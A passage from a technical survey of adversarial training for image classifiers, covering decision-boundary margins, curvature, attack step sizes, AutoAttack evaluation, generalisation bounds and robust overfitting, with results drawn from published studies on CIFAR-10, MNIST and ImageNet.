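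Adversarial training thus fits the boundary to the training radius, and how much protection it gives beyond that radius depends on the data. Training at 0.1 gives a margin ten times the training radius only because no feature has a value between 0.1 and 1. If there were a hundred more features of value 0.2, the classifier trained at 0.1 would use them too, and it would fail at 0.27.

So far, every input in a class has been identical. If each feature also carries independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some inputs land on the wrong side even without an attack. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that the rule above still gives the best linear classifier in this setting. They call the operation soft thresholding. Applied to the example, it gives these accuracies:

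| Training radius | No attack | Attack radius 0.03 | Attack radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% | 85.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.03 | 95.6% | 87.7% | 45.6% |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 83.4% | 81.6% |

The classifier whose training radius matches the attack has the highest accuracy in each column. The weak features help classify unperturbed inputs, so dropping them lowers accuracy on those inputs by 12.8 points. Training at 0.1 also gives lower accuracy against the weaker attack than training at 0.03.

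How much accuracy adversarial training loses depends on the norm and the data. For an l2 ball, the attack subtracts ε times the l2 norm of the weights from the classifier's margin. This penalty is the same for all weights of unit length, so it doesn't favour one feature over another. Dobriban and colleagues show that with two equally common classes and this kind of noise, the best ordinary classifier is also the best l2-robust one. When one class is more common, no classifier is best at both tasks. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) analysed linear classifiers on data with several types of feature and found directions that training can defend without losing accuracy. The simplest case is a feature unrelated to the class, because giving it zero weight prevents attacks through that feature without reducing accuracy.

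With three classes, a robust boundary can differ more drastically from the ordinary one. Dobriban and colleagues consider three overlapping groups of points along a line, with 30% of the points in the middle group and 35% in each of the others. The best ordinary classifier gives the middle group its own interval. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower error under attack, because a narrow interval is open to attack from both sides. For the l2 attack they study, the best interval classifier makes the middle region either at least 2ε wide or empty. A small change in class frequencies can make the region vanish suddenly.

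### Measuring margins in deep networks

A deep network's decision boundary can curve, and each image has its own margin, which is its distance to the boundary. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) distinguish this margin from the logit margin, a measure of the network's confidence. The logit margin is the network's raw output for the true class minus its highest raw output for any other class. Multiplying all the outputs by ten makes the logit margin ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary.

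The margin also depends on the direction in which the boundary is closest, which is rarely a typical direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the geometry of adversarial examples, reports that the boundary is usually far from an image in a random two-dimensional slice of the input space, even when it is very close in an adversarial direction. Researchers therefore use attacks to estimate margins. A common choice is DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The length of the total change is an upper bound on the margin, because a smaller change may also cross the boundary.

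Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track margins during training. Their main example was a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs (passes over the data) on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. After each epoch, they measured the margins of 1,000 random images from the training and test sets. In ordinary training, the average margin jumped after the first epoch and then declined while test accuracy was still improving. Training images were no further from the boundary than test images. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, describe a similar pattern, in which ordinary training raises the smallest margin but lowers the average one.

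Mickisch and colleagues then repeated the experiment, replacing half the images in every batch with PGD examples. The average margin stayed relatively high, and it declined later and less than in ordinary training. On MNIST, the average l2 margin rose slightly during adversarial training and ended nearly twice as large as after ordinary training. Since the architectures were the same, a lack of capacity can't explain why margins shrink in ordinary training. The PGD attack used the l-infinity norm, so the larger l2 margins are another case of training against one kind of perturbation improving robustness to a different kind. These datasets are simple, and Mickisch and colleagues did not report adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They recommend checking DeepFool's margin estimates with stronger attacks or formal verification.

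Correctly and incorrectly classified images differed in ways the averages don't show. Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary, and their margins kept shrinking under both kinds of training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss pulls the boundary towards these images to bring them onto the correct side. Adversarial training thus aims to move the boundary across misclassified images while keeping it away from the others, and these two aims can conflict.

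### Margins that shrink during adversarial training

Even among correctly classified images, adversarial training does not increase every margin. Xu and colleagues studied this by calculating the speed of the boundary relative to each image, which is the rate at which its margin changes as the weights change. For an l-infinity margin, the speed is

s = (∇_θφ · θ′) / ‖∇ₓφ‖₁

Here φ is the true class's logit margin, θ′ is the direction and rate of the weight update, and both gradients are taken at the boundary point nearest to the image. The numerator is how fast the update raises the margin at that point, and the denominator is how steeply the margin changes with the input. If an update raises the margin by 0.2 and the denominator is 10, the boundary moves about 0.02, or 5/255, away from the image.

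Xu and colleagues measured how the decision boundary moves during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using two copies of a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers. One copy had received some ordinary training and had no robust accuracy. The other had received some adversarial training and had a robust accuracy of 42% under PGD-20. They ran one iteration of adversarial training on each, using PGD-10 with a radius of 8/255, and calculated the boundary's speed relative to each correctly classified image in the batch. Among images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update had used these same images.

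The min-max objective permits this because it averages the loss over images, so a large improvement for one image can outweigh a deterioration for another. Later updates may reverse the movement, so the final margins can't be inferred from a single iteration. Still, the result helps explain how robust accuracy can rise while many images remain vulnerable to attack.

Xu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to using one radius for all images. PGD training uses the loss inside a fixed ball and never measures the margin. Dynamics-Aware Robust Training instead gives each image a penalty that falls exponentially with its estimated margin, so images close to the boundary contribute most to the loss. The penalty is zero for images beyond a chosen distance, so training stops pushing the boundary away from them. Xu and colleagues report better robustness than existing defences at several radii.

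A fixed radius can also push the boundary too far. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) compares networks trained with different radii and reports that, as the radius grows, more images acquire margins in adversarial directions that are larger than robustness requires. The altered images can then cross well into a region occupied by natural images of another class, which may be one reason for the loss of ordinary accuracy. Similarly, in the linear example, training at 0.1 sacrifices accuracy to gain a margin of 1.0 that the objective never required.

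### Flatter boundaries and loss surfaces

Adversarial training also changes the shape of the boundary. Curvature measures how quickly a surface bends away from a flat plane. For the loss, high curvature means that the gradient changes quickly as the image changes. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) compared ResNet-18 networks before and after a short period of training on adversarial examples, which came from DeepFool rather than PGD. The networks had already finished ordinary training, which helped to separate the effect of the adversarial examples from other changes during training. The further training lasted 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

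After adversarial training, slices through the input space showed decision boundaries that were flatter and further from the image. For a numerical comparison, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has 3,072 eigenvalues, each giving the curvature in one direction. They estimated the eigenvalues from differences between gradients at nearby points, because the curvature at a single point can miss bends on the scale of an attack. On average over 100 test images, a few directions had high curvature and many had almost none. Adversarial training greatly reduced the high values.

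A flatter loss helps simple attacks catch up with complex ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 4/255:

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After training on adversarial examples | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, replacing FGSM with PGD-20 lowers accuracy by 37.8 points. After adversarial training, the difference is 4.1 points. If the gradient barely changes within the ball, recomputing it after every step strengthens the attack very little.

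Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived bounds on the smallest l2 change that fools the network, under the assumption that the loss near the image is quadratic. Let c be the increase in loss needed for a misclassification, g the gradient at the image and ν the highest curvature in any direction. The smallest change is at least

(√(‖g‖² + 2νc) − ‖g‖) / ν

If c and ‖g‖ are both 1, the lower bound is 1 when the loss is flat, 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.25 when ν is 24. An upper bound has the same form, with ‖g‖ replaced by the part of the gradient that points in the direction of highest curvature, so the bounds are equal when the gradient points exactly in that direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for typical random directions.

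Flatness could still accompany robustness without contributing to it. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without using any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, penalises the squared difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short step away in the FGSM direction. They trained ordinary networks for 20 more epochs with this penalty, then attacked them with PGD-20 at a radius of 8/255. They compared the results with Mądry and colleagues' figures for adversarial training.

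| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE gives most of the robustness of adversarial training. The wider network also kept 41.1% accuracy against PGD with 100 steps and 44.5% against SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from outputs, so misleading gradients probably don't explain its robustness. This is good evidence that lower curvature contributes to robustness. CURE still falls 7.4 and 4.4 points short of adversarial training, perhaps because the quadratic approximation misses more complicated bends or because its settings were not ideal.

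A flat boundary doesn't guarantee robustness. All four classifiers in the linear example have perfectly flat boundaries, but they fail at radii from 0.069 to 1.0. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue more generally that how easily an attack succeeds depends on the distance to the boundary, whatever its shape. This also resolves an apparent conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. A linear function is robust if its score is large relative to the l1 norm of its weights, but many small weights can add up to a norm large enough to make it vulnerable.

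### Fifty directions around an image

An attack usually finds one nearby point on the boundary, which gives no information about other directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the boundary in up to 50 directions around each image. They first searched for the shortest l2 change that altered the predicted class, then repeatedly searched for the shortest such change at right angles to all the previous ones. They also sampled 100 random combinations lying between these directions and measured how far the image could be moved along each before the class changed.

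The main experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. Paiton and colleagues compared two architectures, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an l2 radius of 0.5. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so an l2 change of 0.5 is as large as changing all 3,072 values by about 2.3 on the scale from 0 to 255.

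In both kinds of network, the boundary was close in many directions at once. The distance to it grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, mostly over the first few. Adversarial examples therefore lie in many directions around an image, rather than being the rare, isolated points that some early explanations suggested. Adversarial training moved the boundary away in all these directions and made its distance more even across them. The type of training mattered much more than the architecture.

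Paiton and colleagues also calculated accuracy for changes of a fixed length along each direction. The table shows the nearest direction and the tenth.

| l2 length of the change | Ordinary training, nearest | Ordinary training, tenth | Adversarial training, nearest | Adversarial training, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
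| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

The adversarially trained network kept part of its accuracy at twice its training radius but lost almost all of it at four times that radius. The test used only 100 images, so each image changes the measured accuracy by about one percentage point.

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in networks with smooth activation functions, since the kinks in rectified linear units have no second derivative. They derived a formula for the curvature of the boundary itself, which they say corrects errors in earlier work. In an analysis of 50 images, adversarial training flattened the boundary both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The flattening was stronger close to the images, and clearer in adversarial directions than in random ones. This supports the conclusion of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with a more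 direct measurement and a different training attack.

Adversarial training also changed which classes lay on the other side of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues recorded the class that each of the 50 directions led to and calculated the entropy of the results, which is higher when more classes appear and when they appear more evenly. In the ResNet-50, entropy rose for eight of the ten original classes, with the largest increase for deer (from 1.41 to 1.98), and fell for birds and ships. In the WideResNet, it rose for only six classes, so this effect is less consistent than the changes in distance and curvature.

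Paiton and colleagues interpret the wider mix as a weaker link between closeness in the input space and similarity of meaning. However, the changes often looked more meaningful after adversarial training. To turn a boat into a car, for example, the attack had to add shapes resembling wheels. The length of a change alone is a poor guide to what a person would notice, since one ship could pass for a car after a change of length 1.12, while a horse was still clearly a horse after a change of 1.2.

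The study covers 50 of the 3,072 possible directions at right angles to one another, and its search gives upper bounds on the distances. Paiton and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network once. Results on MNIST varied little across repeated runs and were largely consistent with those on CIFAR-10.

### Flat boundaries and query-based attacks

A flatter boundary may also help some attackers. In a decision-based attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's weights and can only submit images and record the predicted labels. In many such attacks, the attacker finds a point on the boundary, submits images close to it and uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. The estimate is more accurate if the boundary is flat, because a flat surface faces the same way everywhere.

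Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this argument on two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training. They ran three decision-based attacks on 300 ImageNet images. Two of the attacks, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, needed changes of almost the same size to fool the ordinary network. On the adversarially trained network, GeoDA needed much smaller changes than HopSkipJump for the same number of queries, probably because GeoDA assumes a boundary with low curvature.

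Rahmati and colleagues also defined the robustness gain, which is the l2 size of the change needed to fool the adversarially trained network divided by the size needed to fool the ordinary one. For DeepFool, a white-box attack, the average size was 3.618 for the adversarially trained network and 0.209 for the ordinary one, a gain of about 17. Decision-based attacks gave lower gains, especially with few queries, so Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is less effective against these more realistic attackers.

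The ratio may also be lower because an attack with few queries often changes the input more than necessary, even against an ordinary network. This increases the denominator and can lower the ratio without making the adversarially trained network any easier to fool. For any number of queries, that network still required larger changes than the ordinary one. The flatter boundary reduces the attacker's work more clearly than it reduces the size of the change. DeepFool, for example, needed a median of two iterations on the adversarially trained network and four on the ordinary one.

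### What the objective leaves free

The min-max objective depends only on the network's outputs inside the training balls, so two networks that differ only outside them have the same objective value. Suppose a classifier of a single grey pixel must give the correct label for every value from 112 to 128. Its boundary could lie at 129 or at 200, and if the loss at every value from 112 to 128 were the same in both cases, the objective would be too.

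For colour photographs, the unconstrained region contains almost all possible images. In an l-infinity ball of radius 8, each pixel value can take at most 17 of its 256 possible levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so the ball contains at most about one in 10³⁶¹⁸ of all possible images. The balls around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images together cover less than one part in 10³⁶⁰⁰. Most images outside the balls look like static, but some are brighter, blurred or rotated versions of the training photographs.

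Any robustness outside the balls therefore has to come from something other than the constraint. In the linear example, it comes from the classifier's flat boundary, which can't bend back just beyond the training radius. A deep network's boundary can bend, but minimizing cross-entropy can push it further out. The loss at the edge of the ball keeps falling as the true class becomes more probable, and if the output changes gradually, high confidence at the edge means that the boundary lies some distance beyond it. The low curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Paiton and colleagues measured makes robustness beyond the ball more likely, but doesn't guarantee it for any particular image or direction.

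Training with a single FGSM step can leave the decision boundary distorted even inside the balls of allowed perturbations around the training images, so that adversarial examples lie between the original image and the end of the step.

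## Changing the step size, the number of steps or the update rule at test time

An attacker can stay within the perturbation ball used in training but change the size or number of the steps, or choose their direction by a rule other than the sign of the gradient. Networks trained with several PGD steps usually withstand such changes. Many of the changes weaken the attack, and the strongest attacks so far have lowered these networks' accuracy to only a few percentage points below the figures first published.

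### How far an attack can reach

PGD can move a pixel value from its starting point by at most the number of steps times the step size. The CIFAR-10 training attack of Mądry and colleagues takes seven steps of 2 in a ball of radius 8, so it can move a pixel value by up to 14. This is enough to reach the edge of the ball from the original image, but not to cross its full width of 16. If a random start puts a pixel value at the bottom of its range, 8 below the original, it can climb only to 6 above the original. Seven steps of 0.5 can move a pixel value by at most 3.5, so an attack that takes them from the original image in effect searches a ball of radius 3.5.

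The cost of a short reach is easy to calculate if the loss is a straight slope, so that each pixel value has one best direction throughout the ball. With a uniformly random start, the results are:

| Attack | Distance covered | Average final change in the best direction | Share of the largest possible rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps of 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
| 7 steps of 2 | 14 | 7.9 | 98% |
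| 10 steps of 2 | 20 | 8 | 100% |

Keeping the seven steps but cutting their length to 0.5 would therefore raise the measured robust accuracy, although the network and its adversarial examples had not changed. Croce and colleagues warn more generally that a poor choice of step size or number of steps can make a network look more robust than it is. A fair test of a new step size needs enough steps to cross the ball.

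Very long steps prevent the search from settling anywhere between the corners of the ball. A step of 16 sends a pixel value to one end of its range from any starting position, unless its gradient is exactly zero, so the search jumps from corner to corner.

### More steps and more restarts

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly under the attack used in training, which takes seven steps of size 2, and 45.8% under twenty steps of the same size. The greater distance that twenty steps can cover probably explains little of this difference, since seven steps would already achieve 98% of the possible increase in loss if the loss were linear. More likely, the gradient changes within the allowed range of perturbations, and the attack needs the extra steps to correct its direction. Mądry and colleagues tried other settings, but none lowered accuracy much further.

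Stronger attacks on the published network reduced its accuracy only slightly further. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reports 45.3% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps. Under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking, accuracy is 44.0%.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of random starts separately:

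| Steps | One start | Twenty starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

More starts helped the attacker more than longer runs did, but took more computation. Twenty starts of 40 steps need 800 gradients per image, while a single run of 100 steps needs 100. The largest combination needs 2,000 gradients per image and lowers accuracy by 3.9 points compared with the training attack.

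Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did slightly better still. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. With up to 5,000 queries, it reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network to 88.6%, so adding PGD steps does not replace testing with a different kind of search.

### A twentyfold change in step size

Croce and Hein, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tested the effect of step size. They attacked dozens of published networks using PGD with steps of one tenth, one quarter and two times the perturbation radius. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts, so even the attack with the shortest steps could cross the ball of allowed perturbations several times.

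The table shows four of their CIFAR-10 results. Two of the networks were trained with PGD, one by Mądry and colleagues and a larger one from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020). Another was trained with feature scattering, a different form of adversarial training, and the last with a method that controls the network's level sets, the surfaces on which an output stays constant. The radius is 8/255, or very slightly less for the last network.

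| Network | Steps of ε/10 | Steps of ε/4 | Steps of 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | 56.87% | 56.82% | 57.55% | 53.42% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 36.64% |
| Level-set control | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 40.22% |

Mądry and colleagues trained their network with steps of ε/4. Shortening the attack's steps to ε/10 at test time raised the network's accuracy by 0.1 points, and lengthening them to 2ε raised it by 1.6 points. The network by Rice and colleagues was even less sensitive. With 100 steps and five restarts, the step size hardly matters for these two networks, although Chiang and colleagues had called iterative attacks without restarts highly sensitive to it. Momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next step, also made little difference. It lowered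 the accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues from 46.46% to 44.99% with the longest steps and by no more than 0.02 points with steps of ε/4.

Feature scattering's accuracy falls by 10 points when the attack's steps grow to twice the radius, although steps that long work badly against most other networks. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences distort the loss so much that ordinary gradient steps fail, and that PGD with huge steps succeeds because it acts like an informed random search. A strong dependence on step size is therefore a warning sign of gradient masking.

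However, a network isn't necessarily robust just because its accuracy doesn't depend on the step size. The level-set network has the same accuracy at all three step sizes, but AutoAttack almost halves it. This network gives the true class a probability so close to 1 that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient is rounded to zero, and without a gradient, an attack can't make progress at any step size. When Croce and Hein divided the network's outputs by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, PGD worked far better.

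### How AutoAttack chooses its steps

Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, sets its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the radius, which can cross the ball at once, and shortens them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
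- The highest loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

Each time Auto-PGD halves its step size, it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. This lets it explore the ball with long steps early on, then refine the best point found with shorter ones. If the step size halved at every checkpoint, an attack with radius 8 would start with a step size of 16, reach the usual step size of 2 after 57 steps, and end at about 0.06.

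AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two loss functions. One is cross-entropy. The other, the difference of logits ratio, is designed to avoid the rounding problem:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other output) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the network's raw output for the true class, and z₁ and z₃ are its highest and third-highest outputs. If the outputs are 5, 4 and 2, and the true class has the 5, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or about −0.33. Multiplying all three outputs by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient doesn't vanish when the network is extremely confident. The loss becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the image. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

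The other two attacks are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. It was 3 points for the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues.

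Across 43 networks, changing the loss lowered average accuracy under attack by 4 to 5 points, while adapting the step size lowered it by only 1 or 2. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step attack left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size, left 54.00%. With the new loss, the averages were 50.47% and 48.53%. The best fixed step size also varied from network to network, which is a good reason to set it automatically.

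Even with more steps, a single attack can miss weaknesses that a different attack finds. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a defence that adds ten "adversarial" classes, built from PGD examples, to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The network kept 54.25% accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps but did worse under AutoAttack. The paper's explanation is that the new classes are oriented towards PGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's continued popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

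### Different attacks in training and testing

Croce and Hein changed the attack only after training. Tian and Mao (2025) also changed the update rule during training. Their paper, *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, develops a theory that allows the training and test attacks to differ.

The theory describes each attack as a map that takes an image, its label and the current weights, and returns an altered image inside the ball. The map π alters images during training, and J alters them during evaluation. J can be the same attack as π, a stronger one, or no attack. The generalisation gap for J is the expected loss on new images minus the loss on the training images, with J applied to both. Tian and Mao call the gap mismatched if J and π differ.

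The mismatched gap can be small even when robustness does not carry over from one attack to the other. Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of training images and 15% of new images under π, but 95% and 97% under J. The mismatched gap is only 2 points, yet the network has almost no defence against J.

Tian and Mao relate the gap to a property they call expansiveness, which measures how much an attack's output can change when the network's weights change slightly:

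q(J) = sup ‖J(x; y, w) − J(x; y, w′)‖ / ‖w − w′‖

The supremum (least upper bound) is taken over all images x with labels y, and all pairs of weights w and w′ that differ by more than a small threshold c. The threshold is needed because the sign function jumps at zero. For example, a pixel's gradient might be −0.001 under weights w and 0.001 under slightly different weights w′. With a step size of 2, sign-PGD (the usual kind) moves the pixel value down by 2 under w and up by 2 under w′, a difference of 4. An attack that multiplies the step size by the raw gradient moves it by 0.002 in each direction, a difference of 0.004.

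Tian and Mao move between these two extremes by replacing sign(g) with tanh(γg), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With γ = 10, the two movements in the example differ by about 0.04. With γ = 100,000, they differ by 4, as they do with the sign function.

### The form of the bound

The proof compares two training runs whose datasets differ in one image. Most updates use the same image in both runs, but once the weights differ, the attack alters that image differently in each run, which can drive the weights further apart. The expansiveness of π limits this divergence. After training, the test attack J acts on two slightly different networks, and its expansiveness limits how far their losses can differ. If exchanging one training image changes the expected loss on any image by at most ρ, the expected generalisation gap is also at most ρ.

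With n training images and T updates, the resulting bound has the form

gap ≤ (L₁ q(J) + L₂) · (2L₂/nβ) · Σₜ (2 + q(π)Γ/β)ᵗ + L₁ Q · 2ε√d

The sum runs from t = 0 to T. L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the loss can change with the image and with the weights. Γ and β do the same for the gradient with respect to the weights. Q is the probability that the two runs end with weights closer together than the threshold used for q(J), and d is the number of pixel values. The factor 2ε√d is the distance between opposite corners of the ball, about 3.5 for CIFAR-10 when pixels run from 0 to 1.

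If the expansiveness of J stays bounded however small the threshold, the last term disappears and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The expansiveness has no such limit when the test attack is sign-PGD, so Tian and Mao could prove only that the bound approaches a constant as the training set grows. For smooth update rules, they show that the limit on expansiveness rises with the step size and the number of steps, which links these settings to generalisation.

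The bound gives little information about the size of any real gap. The base of the powers is at least 2, so the sum more than doubles with every update. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs in batches of 128, as Tian and Mao did, takes about 78,000 updates, which makes the sum enormous. The bound is more useful as a guide to which quantities might matter. Tian and Mao warn that an upper bound can guarantee good performance but may not explain poor generalisation, because the true gap can be far below it. They use experiments to connect expansiveness with robust overfitting.

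### Replacing the sign function

Tian and Mao trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and SVHN, replacing the sign function with tanh(γg) for values of γ from 1 to 100,000. They measured each network's error on training and test images under its own training attack, under sign-PGD, and with no attack.

Lower values of γ gave smaller generalisation gaps under all three conditions. With γ = 100,000, test error under attack began to rise after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, which is the usual pattern of robust overfitting, but this did not happen with γ = 10. Training with the raw gradient also kept the gaps small throughout.

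The networks trained with a low γ or the raw gradient resisted their own attack but were highly vulnerable to sign-PGD, which uses a different update rule inside the same ball. They were vulnerable even on the images used in training, so the failure can't come from the images being new.

The theory attributes the smaller gaps to lower expansiveness, but the training attacks were also much weaker. All variants on CIFAR-10 used ten steps with a nominal step size of 2/255. For sign-PGD, this covers a distance of 20, more than the width of the ball. The other rules multiply the nominal step by a number that depends on the gradient, and the gradient is usually small. Suppose the loss rises by 1 along a straight slope from the image to the worst corner of the ball. The average gradient entry is then about 0.01, and ten steps move a typical pixel value by the following amounts on the scale from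 0 to 255:

| Update rule | Movement in ten steps, before projection |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.2 |
| tanh, γ = 10 | 2.1 |
| tanh, γ = 100 | 15.6 |
| Sign | 20 |

Even if the gradients were ten times as large, the raw-gradient attack would move a typical value by only about 2. Training with it may therefore be close to ordinary training, which would explain the small gaps, the collapse under sign-PGD, and the improvement in accuracy on unaltered images as γ fell. Tian and Mao suggest that the loss of ordinary accuracy in adversarial training could be a side effect of the sign function. This can't be the whole explanation, because the linear classifiers of Dobriban and colleagues lose accuracy even with unlimited data, where there is no generalisation gap.

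Tian and Mao controlled the step length more carefully in a second set of experiments. Sign-PGD takes the steepest step available when an l-infinity ball limits each step. They replaced this step ball with l_p balls for other values of p, all scaled to the same volume. The training images still had to stay in the usual l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. For p = 2, each step follows the raw gradient, rescaled to a fixed length. For p = 1, each step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient.

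Higher p generally led to larger gaps, and nearly all the networks with p of 1.3 or more had gaps above 30 points. Sign-PGD, the limit as p grows, was the strongest attack of the family. Tian and Mao explain the trend by a lower limit on how sharply each rule's update changes with the gradient. This limit increases with p.

But equal volume does not make the attacks equally strong. With p = 1, ten steps can alter at most ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the small gap at p = 1 again results from a very weak attack. The p = 2 result is more informative because ten steps would move each value by almost 10 if the movement were spread evenly, enough to reach the edge from the centre. These networks overfitted badly even though the attack used no sign function. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of expansiveness from the effect of training on a stronger attack.

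An attack can use the raw gradient and still be strong. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed why earlier attempts to drop the sign function had failed, and designed a raw-gradient attack that outperformed PGD in various settings without extra computation. The weakness Tian and Mao found therefore applies only to their version of the raw-gradient attack, with its particular step size.

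### Robust overfitting: the same attack on new images

A network can also do much worse in testing than in training when the attack has not changed at all. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked test error under PGD-10. Shortly after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, the error reached its lowest point, 43.2%. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The same pattern appeared on other datasets:

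| Dataset | Radius | Lowest test error under PGD | Final test error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, training for too long lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, about five times the largest difference that changing the step size made for the network by Mądry and colleagues. Someone who compares accuracy on training images under the training attack with accuracy on test images under a new attack could therefore easily blame the new attack for a drop that comes mostly from switching to test images.

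The simplest remedy is to stop training early. When Rice and colleagues kept the best version of a network from plain PGD training, its test error of 43.2% matched the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which many had regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD training. TRADES needed early stopping too, since in their own run its error rose from a low of 44.1% to 50.6% by the end. They chose the best versions using the test set, which slightly understates the error. Using a separate validation set avoids this.

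Smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images each failed to beat early stopping when used alone. Adding unlabelled images sometimes produced a better network, but the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

The cause of robust overfitting is still in dispute. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, list explanations that include sharp minima in the loss, altered images that no longer fit their labels, and the memorisation of difficult examples. Some of these explanations conflict. In one, the cause is training images with a high loss under attack, while in another it is those with a low loss.

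They ran their own experiment to test whether the altered images become harder to learn from. At various points during PGD training, they saved the network and used PGD to alter every training and test image against it. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images, with no further attack, and tested it on the altered test images. On CIFAR-10, the new networks' average test error rose from 3.6% to 23.9% between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, just as robust overfitting set in. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, the error stayed low.

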